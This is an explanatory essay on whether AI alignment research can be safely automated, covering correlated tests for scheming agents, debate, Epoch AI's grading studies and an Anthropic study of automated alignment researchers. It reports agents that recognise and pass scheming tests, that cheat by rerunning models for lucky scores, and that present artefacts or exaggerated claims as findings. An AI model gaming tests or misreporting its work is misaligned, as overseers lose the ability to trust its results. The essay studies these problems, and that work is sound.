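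But perhaps half of all scheming agents can recognise this type of test and pass all ten, while the other half fail all ten. A scheming agent still has a 50% chance of passing the first test, so a pass doubles the odds that the agent is not scheming. An agent that passes the first test is then certain to pass the other nine, so those passes add no information. After ten passes, the risk that the agent is scheming is still 33%.

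Developers usually won't know which of these situations they are in. The middle row of the table gives a 10% chance to the second.

| Relation between the ten tests | Ten passes multiply the odds by | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 10% chance that they stand or fall together | about 20 | 4.8% |
| Certain to stand or fall together | 2 | 33% |

A 10% chance of a shared flaw makes the risk about 50 times higher than with independent tests. Running 90 more tests of the same type would hardly help, because the risk would still be about 4.8%. A single test that didn't share the flaw would help more.

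Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. They expect such dependence to be a worse problem in research by AI agents, because the agents share weights and training data, while human researchers differ more from one another. Reviewers can share biases too. Some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but comparing papers in pairs won't reveal all of them. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records how each landed and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

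Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once. Developers could avoid some of the difficulty by having an agent select a few key papers, but they would then depend on the agent to judge which papers matter.

### Why splitting up the question may not be enough

Debate and recursive reward modelling are both meant to break a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues think some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a new agent, and experts may disagree. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of safety research.

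Combining the results is a separate difficulty. In the debate about counting primes, a wrong total meant that at least one smaller count was wrong too. In the honesty example, every result is correct and only the way the developers combine them is wrong. A debate that narrowed the dispute to one test would end with the judge confirming that the test was sound. Assistants that each reviewed one test could also report accurately and still leave the overseer with the wrong conclusion.

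An opposing debater could instead point out that all ten tests have the same weakness. That might work well if the weakness were easy to see. But if the debaters are copies of one model, both may miss it. Even if one of them raises it, the judge has to decide how likely it is. In the example, a 1% chance that the tests all succeed or fail together gives a risk of 0.6%, compared with 4.8% for a 10% chance. Experts could easily disagree about whether 1% or 10% is closer to the truth, and there may be no experiment that would settle it.

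Developers could also train agents on similar tasks that have known answers and hope that the skill carries over. To get an agent that designs good honesty tests, for instance, they might train it to predict the results of existing ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent could become good at predicting their results without learning what makes a test useful. To find out whether the skill carried over, developers would have to judge the tests the agent designed, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place. Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalization avoid this problem by keeping correct labels to score the student model.

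### Research tasks graded by hand

The research group Epoch AI has tested how well current models do the kind of work its own staff do, including planning research projects and designing graphics. People graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones.

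One of GPT-6 Astra's research errors looked plausible. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, and a reader who saw only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it. Only someone who knew how such experiments work and checked the set-up could see that the failures came from the shortage of tokens.

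In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of those two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings.

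The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a reason not to let another model do the grading, at least without checking its grades against those of experts. But Epoch's graders caught these errors, so the study doesn't show that errors in AI research escape expert reviewers. It also covers only one organisation's work, and models are improving at that work. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

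Exaggerated claims matter much less when researchers can measure the result directly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", but researchers can run an agent's technique and measure the improvement, whatever the agent claims.

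### The case for automating empirical research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can check a good deal of safety research this way. He distinguishes three kinds of research: work that aims to improve a number; normal science, where people test hypotheses by experiment or check the mathematics; and conceptual research, where they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He argues that people have a good record of judging normal science, but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism.

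Carlsmith thinks much safety research is normal science and AI agents could do a huge amount of it. Some of that work could test and improve oversight methods, which would then help people judge conceptual research. He doesn't assume the methods will be good enough. For example, he thinks it would be hard to use them to help average online workers evaluate new string theory research.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that experiments can provide the missing check. They point out that even apparently crisp work involves many judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how to interpret them. An experiment can show that an oversight method works on questions with known answers, but someone still has to judge whether it will work on questions without them. The disagreement is largely about how serious a problem these judgements pose. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying them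 with research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, so that researchers know the answers but the model does not.

The best evidence for Carlsmith's view comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, training the model for about half an hour at a time and sharing their results. Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the method failed to improve on any of them.

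For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

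The size of the agents' lead over people depends on which results one compares. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

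The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, most of them because an agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that the agents were also least likely to reveal in their reasoning.

### What the benchmarks leave out

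Even with benchmarks to decide which methods worked, people had to judge what the scores meant. According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. Yet scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each method passed the check for degradation because its drop was within the margin of error, but the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

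The ten drops are harder to dismiss together than separately. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. That figure overstates the evidence because the tests used the same 200 prompts and some used the same model, so the results weren't independent. But ten drops out of ten still suggest a real decline that didn't show up in the separate checks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but doesn't establish that capabilities are unchanged.

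The choice of benchmarks also mattered, because when the agents worked towards only one, their improvements didn't carry over to others. People had chosen and inspected the benchmarks in advance, and the experiment doesn't show that agents could do this equally well. It also doesn't cover bad behaviour that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that their results may not apply to the hard-to-judge research that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

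In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in automated behavioural tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This setup is closer to the plan of having each generation help align the next. But a high score on these tests is only indirect evidence of how a model will behave in use, and developers would still have to combine it with other evidence.

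Patel (2026) summarises Paul Christiano's view in the introduction to *Paul Christiano*, a November interview. Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, expects better graders, which score a model's work during training, and fixes for the ways models exploit them to help for only the next few generations of models. He thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. If they do, people may have to decide whether to rely on safety research that they can't fully check.
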